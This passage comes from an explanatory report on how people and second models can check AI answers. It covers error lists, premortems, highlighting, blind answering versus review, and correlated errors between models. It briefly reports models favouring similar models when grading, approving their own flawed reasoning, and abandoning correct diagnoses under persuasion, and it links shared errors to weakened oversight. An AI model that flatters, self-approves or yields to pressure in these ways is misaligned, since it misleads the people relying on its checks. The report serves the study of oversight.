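|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units and strength of the liquid | 2 mg per mL instead of 20 | 4 mL | 10 times too much | No, the milligrams are right |
| Body weight | 44 lb entered as 44 kg | 0.88 mL | 2.2 times too much | Yes, the total is 35.2 mg |
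| Dosing interval | Whole day's amount every 12 hours | 0.8 mL | Twice too much | Yes, the total is 32 mg |
| Maximum dose | Limit ignored | 0.4 mL | None for this child | Not applicable |

The strength of the liquid is the first thing to check. A mistake in it changes the result tenfold, and neither 0.4 mL nor 4 mL looks strange on an oral syringe. The mistakes in weight and interval each roughly double the dose, but either one takes the daily total above 30 mg, so looking up the maximum would reveal it. Ignoring the maximum would matter only for a child heavier than 37.5 kg. The person can check the strength on the bottle, the weight on a scale, and the interval and the maximum in the prescribing information.

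Real decimal errors can have the same effect. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* describes 21 reports of medication errors in a neonatal intensive care unit. Six involved a decimal error, and in five of those the infusion rate was ten times too high. Confusing two products can also be dangerous because, according to *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children*, paracetamol drops may be five times as concentrated as the syrup.

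### Tests of lists written in advance

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people find more errors in AI answers if they list the weak points first. In Panaversity's course exercise *The Error Prediction*, students write down where they expect AI to go wrong, put the same question to two models, label the errors in each answer, and compare them with their predictions. The course reports no results. It also has students ask an AI which errors they missed, but that AI may miss some of the same ones.

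The closest evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers have compared lists of possible failures with incidents staff reported. Shebl and colleagues studied two teams that listed what could go wrong in prescribing, giving and monitoring two antibiotics. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams' lists covered 13 of them (59%). Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The teams' estimates of how often each failure happened had little relation to how often staff reported it, though staff don't report every incident.

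In the radiotherapy study, seven staff members agreed on 36 possible failures, which covered 25 of 38 reported incidents (66%). Nine of the 13 they missed were delays or problems with appointments. The work took nearly 30 hours of staff time, so a list that one person writes in a few minutes will probably cover less. These percentages measure only how many incidents were of a kind on the list, and someone can list the right weak point, check it and still overlook the error.

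The omitted doses suggest that a list may not reveal what an AI answer leaves out. The antibiotic teams included people who worked with these medicines, yet they didn't list the possibility that a patient would get no dose. It may help to end every list by asking what a complete answer would contain.

Experience can fill some of the gaps in a list of possible failures. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident-driven FMEA feedback loops*, analysts used more than 15 months of incident reports to add 16 failures missing from the original list. A person who often gives AI the same kind of task could likewise keep a list of the errors they find.

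### Imagining that the answer was wrong

Another way to write the list is to assume that the answer has turned out to be badly wrong and explain why. Managers call this a premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein tells teams to imagine that their project has failed and to ask what went wrong rather than what might go wrong.

The evidence for the premortem is weaker than its reputation suggests. Collins, in *The premortem*, traces the best-known figure to a 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined it had already happened. Klein cites this as a 30% improvement in correctly identifying reasons, but the experimenters didn't assess whether the reasons were any good. A premortem that produces a longer list of weak points could therefore just lead to more time spent on checks that find nothing.

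Collins describes a later experiment that did assess quality. Gallop and colleagues gave teams of experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new fuse to a torpedo. Expert judges found that teams using a premortem identified more risks that were both creative and plausible than teams that brainstormed. The premortem teams were also better at identifying problems that people had missed in the real project the exercise was based on.

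*Improving Planning*, a thesis, reports an experiment in which 52 army cadets worked in teams on six timed field exercises. They committed fewer fouls when they used a premortem than when they used the standard military method, and took no longer to plan. But in a second experiment, with 72 people, a premortem produced no more reasons for failure than asking about the worst case, though it did produce more in a third experiment, with 82 people.

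Several experiments measured confidence instead. In *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020), 53 students reviewed a plan for handling a computer security breach. Confidence in the plan fell more among students who imagined it failing than among those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. Lower confidence is useful only if it leads to a check. In the studies summarised in *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), 2,345 people predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their confidence but did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

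People in Gandhi's studies who imagined failing also tended to blame causes outside their control, such as bad luck. Someone checking an AI answer might similarly list the model's possible mistakes and forget their own, such as typing the child's weight in the wrong unit.

### Highlighting uncertain passages

A system can also mark the doubtful parts itself. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) tested this with 400 people in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad recommendations were about equally common.

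One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third, the system highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability as it wrote them. The fourth got the reasoning without the final answer and had to work that out. On the logic questions, people whose first answer differed from the advice switched to it at these rates:

| | Plain advice | Reminder to verify | Highlighting | Answer left out |
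|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| Advice wrong | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, from 56% to 38%. Useful reliance also fell, from 66% to 52%, though this drop could be due to chance. If both drops are taken at face value, highlighting would prevent more bad switches than good ones only if the advice were wrong in more than 44% of disagreements. An accurate AI would usually be wrong in a much smaller share of them.

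On the jar questions, people who saw highlighting were significantly less likely than people who saw plain advice to adopt a helpful figure completely (30% compared with 47%), but just as likely to move more than halfway towards it. Highlighting therefore made people more hesitant to accept a figure outright, but no better at telling which figures they should accept.

The reminder was the only addition that significantly improved the balance between useful reliance and overreliance, and only on the logic questions. Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so this result may be due to chance, and they warn that people may learn to ignore a message that never changes. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed such experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings help. In one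 study, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice.

Highlighting also slowed people's reading. On the logic questions, those who saw it gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones. The researchers had asked everyone not to consult outside sources, so people couldn't do much with the highlights. Highlighting a doubtful figure should be more useful when people can look it up, as they usually can in practice.

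### Finding the first wrong step

Another weakness of this kind of highlighting is that a word's probability is a poor guide to whether it is wrong. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a puzzle about footballers who swap positions. The model wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder", giving "left" a probability of 77%, when the correct position was right midfielder. Later it began a sentence with "At", which had a probability of only 25% because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. The thresholds that Bo and colleagues used would mark the harmless "At" bright red and leave the mistaken "left" unmarked.

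Wen and colleagues instead make tiny changes to the numbers that represent the preceding words inside the model, then measure how much each word's probability changes. In the example, the probability of "left" fell from 77% to 70%, while the probability of "At" hardly changed. They tested the method on sets of 300 flawed answers to mathematics and logic problems. Under the looser of two criteria, the better version of the method located the first wrong step in 50 to 59% of answers, depending on the model and subject, compared with 28 to 50% for marking the least probable words.

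Even the better method therefore missed the first error in at least two out of five answers. The first error matters most because later steps may depend on it and still be stated with high confidence. Once the model has put Claire in the wrong position, it can repeat that position at the end without any sign of uncertainty. Someone who finds a wrong step should recheck everything that depends on it, including unmarked passages.

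Some steps can be tested without relying on the model's confidence. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program extracts equations while a model is still writing and checks whether the two sides are equal. If they aren't, the program stops the model and prompts it to redo the step. On 2,700 mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of three models by 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points.

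The program checks each equation without using the question, so it can't detect a misreading or a correct calculation from a false premise. In the dose example, a model that took the strength as 2 mg per mL would write 8 / 2 = 4. The program wouldn't flag the tenfold overdose because the arithmetic is correct. A person with "strength of the liquid" at the top of their list would check the strength on the bottle.

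### Showing the evidence before the answer

In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) built a system for food scientists that shows the evidence before the answer. It searches a database of links between foods, chemicals and diseases, then presents a summary and a diagram of what it found. The answer appears after the user ticks a box to say they have reviewed both. People using an earlier version tended to read the answer first and then look for evidence that matched it.

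Six food scientists tried the new system. One studied the diagram before revealing the answer, another found the delay confusing, and two sometimes overlooked the box. One participant wondered why a search about heart disease had found so little, and discovered that the system had searched for the narrower term "pulmonary heart disease". The same participant questioned a claim that blueberries contain curcumin, and found that the source described an experiment in which researchers had injected it.

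The study had no comparison group and didn't measure overreliance. The scientists could notice these problems because they knew roughly what to expect. If the search results lacked relevant information that the user also didn't know, nothing on the screen showed that it was missing. The system also chose the evidence and wrote the summary, so a reader who starts with them has not formed an independent baseline.

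### Lists and marks compared

When people list likely errors before reading an answer, the answer can't influence the list. The list can also expose omissions, which highlighting misses because it can only mark words that are present. But people base their lists largely on the mistakes other people make. Someone used to checking a colleague's report may check that a cited article supports the claim without wondering whether the article exists.

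When the system marks the parts of an answer most likely to be wrong, readers don't have to predict where the errors are. The marks may point to a passage they would never have thought to question. They are least useful when the model is confident and wrong. The marks may also make unmarked text seem safe, particularly to people who check only what looks suspicious.

Knowing how a particular AI fails could make a person's list more useful. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Cabrera and colleagues in which telling people where an AI tended to go wrong improved both their checking and their reliance on the AI in three kinds of task. A person could add these known failures to their list before reading the answer, and look at any highlighting only after checking the items on the list.

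## Experiments on whether the second model sees the first answer

A person who doesn't know where an answer is likely to be wrong can ask a second model to look for errors. Most people would paste in the first answer and ask whether it is correct, but the first answer can then influence the second model's judgment, which a baseline is meant to prevent.

Suppose the question is: "A shop raises a price of £80 by 25%, then cuts the new price by 25%. What is the final price?" The first model answers that the two changes cancel out, so the price is £80. The correct answer is £75, because the price rises to £100 and then falls by £25. A person can use a second model to check this answer in three ways, one of which has two versions:

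| Method | What the second model receives | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Blind answering | The question | Its own answer, for the person to compare with £80 |
| Review | The question, the first answer with its reasoning, and a request to judge it | A verdict on the first answer |
| Solving before reviewing, one session | The same as for a review, plus an instruction to solve the problem before judging | A solution, then a verdict |
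| Solving before reviewing, two sessions | First the question alone; then, in a new session, the question, the first answer and the second model's own solution | A solution, then a verdict |

In the one-session version, the second model has already read "£80" when it starts its own calculation. In the two-session version it has not.

### How a visible answer misleads the reviewer

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes an early test of whether a model judges answers better if it first solves the problem without seeing them. GPT-4 compared two weaker models' answers to ten mathematics questions. It saw each pair in both orders, making 20 judgements for each method, and the researchers counted a failure whenever it called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times when it only reviewed the answers, six times when it had to solve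 the problem first in the same session, and three times when it had its own solution from a separate session.

GPT-4 misjudged at least one elementary problem that it could solve when asked about it separately. When it worked with the answers in view, it often repeated their mistakes exactly. With so few questions, the difference between six failures and three could be chance, but the fall from 14 to three is much harder to explain by chance.

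Solving first in the same session can work better than it did for GPT-4. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that a model accepted only about 1% of wrong answers when it had to commit to its own answer first, even though it could see the other one. Because the two results differ, using a second session is a low-effort precaution.

Reviewing models tend to approve what they see when they have no solution of their own. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a page from a centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that these models recognised more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer with rates of exactly 96% and 25% checks 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong. It approves 864 right answers and 75 wrong ones, so an approved answer is right 92% of the time, compared with 90% before the review.

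Such a reviewer raises fewer false alarms than a blind answerer. It objects to 61 answers, of which 25 (41%) are wrong. The independent checker in the earlier example with ρ = 0.3 exposed 44 errors but required 188 investigations.

Plausible errors are the hardest to catch. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) tested how well a model could detect three kinds of wrong answer to the same 1,929 questions. Its sensitivity was measured with d′, which is 0 when a model can't tell right answers from wrong ones. The model scored 5.1 for answers that belonged to a different question, 3.1 for clearly wrong answers on the right topic and 2.6 for plausible wrong answers.

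More capable models may not make a reviewer's job easier. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) compared seven models on five sets of questions. Larger models and additional training produced more accurate answers, but the justifications for wrong answers did not make the errors easier for raters to detect.

### When the reviewer can't answer the question

A model's own solution is a useful reference only if it is right. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, tested this with 160 questions on business and finance and 40 on mathematics and reasoning. Experts judged 1,200 answers from six models, and five of those models then acted as graders. The researchers measured agreement between graders and experts with kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o had to pick the correct answer from a pair, it scored as follows:

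| Reference answer | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's | 0.92 | 0.83 |

GPT-4o's own answer improved its grading on questions it could answer but seems to have worsened it on questions it could not, although the margins of error overlap. An expert's answer reversed most of that decline. A small model with an expert's answer could grade better than GPT-4o without one.

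References written by GPT-4o and verified by experts also helped the graders. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the graders' overall agreement with the experts was 0.69 with expert references, 0.61 with verified GPT-4o references, and 0.46 with no reference. It fell to 0.21 when the researchers had edited a mistake into the expert's answer. A reference from an unrelated question did less harm than one that was slightly wrong.

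Unverified reference answers can often be wrong. Krumdick and colleagues checked GPT-4's 40 reference answers to the mathematics and reasoning questions in Zheng and colleagues' test set, and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

Later models also depend on the reference. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models marked answers to school and textbook physics questions. Giving the models an official solution reduced the average marking error from 13% to 8% for GPT-5.2 and from 12% to 6.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. Giving them a deliberately false solution made marking much less accurate, and they sometimes gave almost no marks to a correct answer because it differed from the false one. Similarly, if someone gives a reviewing model their own baseline as the reference and that baseline is wrong, the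 model may reject a correct AI answer.

### Stronger reviewers and newer models

The choice of reviewer can determine whether a review helps or does harm. In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) had small models answer each problem four times. When the answers differed, a reviewer saw one solution for each distinct answer, but not how often each answer had come up. A fixed rule then used the reviewer's findings to keep or replace the most common answer.

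Using a stronger model as the reviewer raised accuracy by 5.0, 5.9 and 3.5 percentage points on three sets of problems. When each small model reviewed its own solutions, accuracy fell by 3.3, 2.3 and 2.2 points, because the models approved their own reasoning far too readily. The stronger reviewer had some advantage, since the test included only altered problems that it had already solved correctly. But it also raised accuracy by 2.8 to 6.7 points on the original problems, which were not filtered this way.

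Agrawal and colleagues also work out when a reviewer's approval should overturn a majority. The approval is worth acting on if

P(approve | right) / P(approve | wrong) > odds of the majority answer / odds of its rival

Suppose that answers with three votes out of four are right 75% of the time (odds of 3) and answers with one vote are right 20% of the time (odds of 0.25). The reviewer's approval should then overturn the majority only if it approves right answers more than 3 / 0.25 = 12 times as often as wrong ones. The reviewer in the example based on AICET's figures approves 96% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, a ratio of only 1.3, so its approval should not overturn the majority.

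Reviewing answers is still difficult for recent models. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tested how well models mark mathematics solutions written by people. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, differed from the experts' marks by at least two points on 26% of solutions, and GPT-5.2 did so on 41%. The largest disagreements were most often about how severely to treat an error, with models often giving credit for work that followed from a miscalculation. Deciding how many marks to deduct for an error is harder than finding it, so these rates probably overstate how often the models miss errors altogether.

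Anchoring also persists. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested models that search before answering, and counted wrong answers that named a particular wrong candidate. The anchoring effect was 23 to 26 percentage points for Anthropic's Opus, about 20 for its smaller Haiku 4.5 and about 7 for GLM-5. For Claude Fable 5, too many answers were missing to tell whether there was an effect. Earlier scores can also influence a model acting as a judge, according to *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), so it is safer to leave them out of a request for review.

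### Models given doctors' opinions

A model can also anchor on a person's opinion, as the AI in Everett's trial did when it copied doctors' diagnoses. In Lopez and colleagues' hospital cases, a doctor's accurate notes improved models' performance, while misleading notes usually worsened it.

Reasoning more before answering made some models less vulnerable to misleading notes. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5 was 10.4 points less likely to name the correct diagnosis when given such notes, but only 1.7 to 4.4 points less likely at its higher reasoning settings. Claude Sonnet 4.5's drop ranged from 1.6 to 4.9 points, and more reasoning did not consistently reduce it.

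The statement of doubt mentioned in the section on doctors had a clearer effect. Without its reasoning mode, GPT-5 named the correct diagnosis in 75.5% of runs when it saw only the case and in 65.1% when it also saw misleading notes. The statement closed that gap, and it did the same for Gemini 3 Flash, whose accuracy had fallen from 76.6% to 73.7%. Misleading notes had lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy from 70.5% to 67.3%, and the statement raised it to 73.0%. With the statement, models kept the benefit of accurate notes.

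The statement of doubt did less to restore the correct diagnosis to first place on the list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked the correct diagnosis first in 35.9% of runs with misleading notes and 43.0% after the statement, still below its rate without notes. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash improved little or not at all. GPT-5 also kept repeating many of the most dangerous proposals for next steps, so a statement of doubt is a weaker safeguard than withholding the opinion.

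Lopez and colleagues also argued with models after the models had chosen a diagnosis. GPT-4o abandoned a correct diagnosis 97% of the time when given reasons for a plausible wrong one. GPT-5 did so only 6 to 7% of the time with its reasoning mode on, but when its own diagnosis was wrong, it accepted a correction only about 27% of the time. So a model that keeps its answer in a later discussion may be right or just hard to persuade.

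### Measuring how surprising the first answer is

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, show the second model the first answer but don't ask for its opinion. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The second model reads the question and the first answer, and a program records the probability it assigned to each token in that answer. The program then calculates the cross-model perplexity, or CMP:

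CMP = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens))

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, p is the probability the second model assigns to each token, and the sum is over all T tokens. CMP is 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, so it is high when the second model assigns the answer's tokens low probabilities.

Suppose "£80" consists of two tokens, and the second model gives "£" a probability of 0.8 and "80" a probability of 0.05. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 0.05) = 0.2, so CMP is 5. If the model gives "75" a probability of 0.8, CMP for "£75" is 1.25. The method takes little compute because the second model doesn't have to write anything, but someone using an ordinary chatbot can't normally see these probabilities.

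Gorbett and Jana tested 15 pairs of small models. They measured how often a wrong answer had a higher CMP than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. On multiple-choice questions of general knowledge, CMP averaged 0.73, compared with 0.59 for a measure of the first model's own uncertainty. CMP did better in 12 of the 15 pairs, and individual pairs ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. On arithmetic word problems, CMP averaged 0.62 and the uncertainty measure 0.58. On trivia questions, the uncertainty measure did better, with or without a supporting text.

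CMP fails when the second model shares the first one's mistakes and so gives the wrong words a high probability. For one pair of almost equally accurate models, CMP scored 0.42 on trivia with a supporting text, which is worse than chance. CMP can also flag a correct answer that is worded unusually. In every pair, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so the experiment doesn't show whether a weaker model could do the checking.

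The researchers also compared CMP with blind answering and with a yes-or-no review. These averages cover the pairs in which the second model was more accurate by over five points:

| Method | General knowledge | Trivia with text | Trivia without text | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind answering | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| CMP | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Yes-or-no review | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

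Blind answering did best on all four sets, by the widest margin on arithmetic. A wrong result is not very surprising after wrong steps, which may explain why CMP did so much worse on arithmetic. The yes-or-no review was close to guessing, but these small models had to judge the answer without writing out any reasoning. A larger model that reasons before its verdict should do better.

### Choosing between blind answering and review

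Blind answering is better when the question has a short answer that the second model can probably work out. Agrawal and colleagues used it when they needed correct answers to altered problems. Two models solved each altered problem without seeing the original problem or the proposed answer, and the researchers rejected the altered problem if either model disagreed with that answer.

The second answer should come from a different model where possible. When the model in *Verification Mirage* (2026) re-answered questions about medical images without seeing its first answer, it repeated its original error 79% of the time. Different models can share errors too, but their training isn't identical.

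Review can find errors that a comparison of final answers misses. Suppose the first model correctly answers that an £80 item ends up at £75, but explains that raising a price by 25% and then cutting it by 25% always loses £5. If a second model also gets £75 without seeing that answer, comparing the two reveals no error. A reviewer that reads the explanation could notice that the rule is wrong, since a price of £160 would end at £150.

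Review is also more practical than comparison with a second answer when answers are long, because two reports on the same subject can differ in many harmless ways. The reviewer can check particular claims, such as whether each cited article supports the sentence that cites it. The reviewer should have the articles, since graders did much better with a correct reference than with their own knowledge.

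When both checks are worth the effort, the blind answer should come first. The person saves it, then opens a new session and asks for a review of the first answer. If the second model answers £75 from the question alone but approves the first answer of £80, its approval is poor evidence for £80, and the person needs to work through the calculation.

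## Measurements of how often models make the same mistake

Researchers have measured how often a second model repeats the first one's errors, mostly by giving models tests with known answers.

### Matching wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues, is the largest comparison. It used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions and the other with 349 models and 12,032 questions. On the first, when two models both missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, which is the figure used earlier. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would have given 33%. On the second, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice among the wrong options.

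Any two test-takers would choose the same wrong answer more often than chance, because question writers choose wrong options that look plausible. The percentages alone don't show how much of the matching comes from similarities between the models. But some pairs matched so often that plausible options can't fully explain it. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

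Two models from the same company matched 2 to 7 percentage points more often than other pairs of similar accuracy. On the smaller leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched about 14 points more often than two models of average accuracy. On the larger leaderboard, the difference was about 5 points.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models with a different measure:

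similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would give the same answer. Suppose two models each get 90% of ten-option questions right. If their errors were unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong options, they would agree on 81.1% of questions. If they actually agree on 90%, their similarity is (0.900 − 0.811) / (1 − 0.811) = 0.47. The full version of the measure also uses the probability that each model assigns to each option.

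Goel and colleagues divided the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. Similarity between models rose strongly with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the trend.

When nine models marked other models' written answers without an answer key, they gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51%, against 41% for the small Qwen model).

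### Checkers from another developer

One precaution against shared mistakes is to choose a second model from another developer. Gorbett and colleagues tested this by asking 15 models from five families to judge, yes or no, whether claims were true. On three sets of claims, when a typical pair of models both accepted a claim, it was false 8% to 37% of the time. On a fourth set, of simple statements, the figure was below 3%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, so a current chatbot that does reason first would probably do better.

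To compare families, the researchers trained small classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim was true, so the family comparison may not hold for written answers. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but false agreement was similar, at 9.8% and 8.9% of false claims. With the other type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

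The formula for how often two answerers are both wrong explains why the effect is so small. Suppose two checkers each accept 21% of false claims, close to the average error rate for the first type of classifier:

| Change to the second checker | Error correlation | Both accept a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 9.4% |
| Less similar errors | 0.23 | 8.2% |
| Half the error rate | 0.30 | 6.0% |
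| Half the error rate, more similar errors | 0.40 | 7.2% |

A more accurate checker can therefore be the better choice even if its errors are more similar to the first model's. The most accurate models do tend to make similar errors. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across pairs and datasets, a far larger difference than that between families.

Other measurements suggest that changing developers helps only a little. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) compared nine models from seven families. The error correlation was about 0.44 for the two pairs from the same family and averaged 0.39 for pairs from different families. The highest correlation, 0.60, was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a mixture of fairly easy tests, Chen found average correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them. On a harder one, the averages were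 0.40 and 0.38.

### How many independent votes a group is worth

Someone who consults several models may want to know how much each one adds. A formula from survey statistics converts k opinions with an average error correlation of φ into an equivalent number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If k errors each have variance σ² and their average pairwise correlation is φ, their average has variance σ²·(1 + (k − 1)·φ)/k. The average of n independent errors has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives n = k/(1 + (k − 1)·φ). Nine opinions therefore count as nine votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1.

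Kohli's nine models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. He treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The models' average error correlation was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, two models are equivalent to 1.44 votes, so the other seven add only 0.74. Adding more models at that correlation could not raise the total above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

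The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). On two similar tasks, the best single model beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although identifying that model requires knowing the correct answers. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were right on 90.9% of those. If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would almost never have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered the number of effective votes to 1.94.

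Human annotators scored 5.79 on the same measure, meaning that ten people are worth nearly six votes. Kohli calculated this by drawing ten labels for each pair from the pool of human answers. The comparison with the models is rough because the same pool of people also determined the right answers, and the labels weren't linked to individual annotators. On the other two tasks, people scored 4.8 and 4.0, compared with 2.4 and 2.5 for the models.

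Some of the models' apparent errors were on ambiguous pairs, where the annotators disagreed. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of the overlap. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the annotators gave the same answer, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Models' errors can be even more correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. At the average correlation of 0.77, the three models together are equivalent to 1.18 independent votes. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range of correlations between human forecasters' errors. A surprising event makes every reasonable forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable. A fair comparison would therefore need people and models to answer the same questions.

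### Questions that every model gets wrong

Chen measured how often an entire group of models fails. If every model gives a wrong answer, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a right one. The share of questions that all the models get wrong therefore sets a cap on the accuracy of any vote or selection:

| Task | Questions every model got wrong | Highest accuracy possible by choosing an answer |
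|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, open answers | 17 of 330 (5.2%) | 94.8% |
| Programming | 5 of 63 (7.9%) | 92.1% |
| Science, multiple choice | 0 of 130 | 100% |
| Science, open answers | 10 of 79 (12.7%) | 87.3% |

The mathematics figure comes from 67 models, the best of which was right 83.6% of the time. Choosing a correct answer whenever at least one of the 67 models gave one could therefore add at most 11.2 percentage points. These shares are uncertain because they come from few questions, with 95% confidence intervals of 3.0% to 8.1% for mathematics and 6.2% to 22.0% for open science questions.

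With 52 models and four options, at least one model is likely to pick the right option by luck, so the zero for multiple-choice science doesn't mean that at least one model knew the answer to each question. Removing the options removes most of this luck, which probably explains some of the difference between the two science results.

Error correlations between pairs of models predict too few of these shared failures. From the correlations, Chen calculated that all 67 models should fail on about 2% of the mathematics problems, less than half the actual share. Some problems seem to be difficult for every model, and pairwise correlations don't fully capture this. The discrepancy grows with the number of models and disappears when there are only two, so it doesn't affect someone who compares one model's answer with another's.

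The cap applies to choosing among the models' answers. A person can still find the right answer by looking for outside evidence, if something prompts them to look. Models that are all wrong may still disagree, and on open mathematics problems they usually do. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different families solve problems separately. All four gave the same wrong answer on 0.4% of 500 problems from the collection Chen used, and on none of 60 harder competition problems.

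The four models gave the same wrong answer more often on multiple-choice questions. The rate was 3.0% on the science test Chen used and 14.3% on a test with ten options. The second figure is surprising because more options should make matching errors less likely. However, the four models' most common answer was right on only 37% of the science questions and 46% of the ten-option questions, while Chen's best models scored about 85% on each test. Chen's best model on the ten-option test, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of Liu's four. The gap in scores suggests a problem with Liu's prompts or marking, so his multiple-choice figures may be too high.

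### Asking the same model again

Asking the same model again is easier than finding a second one, but a repeated answer is weak evidence that the answer is right. Ding collected 265,000 answers in total, in the sets of 50 described earlier. On the four-option science questions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the sets. Its most common answer was right in 52% of these highly consistent sets and in 48% of all sets, so a consistent answer was only slightly more likely to be right.

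More consistent models weren't more accurate. GPT-4.1 mini reached 80% agreement less often than the larger GPT-4.1 but was right slightly more often. In a small test with 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its highly consistent answers were wrong 36% of the time, compared with 20% for Sonnet's.

Some of the consistency came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled them, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same most common answer across all three orders on 35% of questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on 56%. Someone who asks the same model again should therefore change the order of the options or the form of the question. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) tested a similar idea by having models describe, in two formal languages, what a program should do. Two wrong descriptions had the same meaning 25.2% of the time when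 both were in the same language and 21.9% of the time when they were in different languages. On a second test, the rates were 10.1% and 5.7%.

Asking a different model usually adds more than asking the same model again. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured errors in rough numerical estimates. On one set of questions, the correlation between errors was 0.91 for two estimates from the same model and 0.59 for estimates from different models. By the averaging formula, averaging two equally good estimates would leave 98% of the typical error if they came from the same model and 89% if they came from different models. Errors were not noticeably more correlated between models from the same family than between other models.

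Chen compared three answers from the best model with one answer each from three models of similar accuracy. The three different models did 2.7 percentage points better on average. But when he combined models without matching their accuracy, a majority vote of three usually did worse than the best of the three.

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the figures look inconsistent because they measure different things. The 60% from Kim and colleagues is how often two models gave the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. If two models are each wrong on 20% of questions and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4% of questions. If 60% of those errors match, the models give the same wrong answer on 6.2% of all questions, and about 92% of the answers they agree on are still right. The 37% from Gorbett and colleagues is the share of jointly accepted claims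 that are false, so it measures the reliability of agreement directly.

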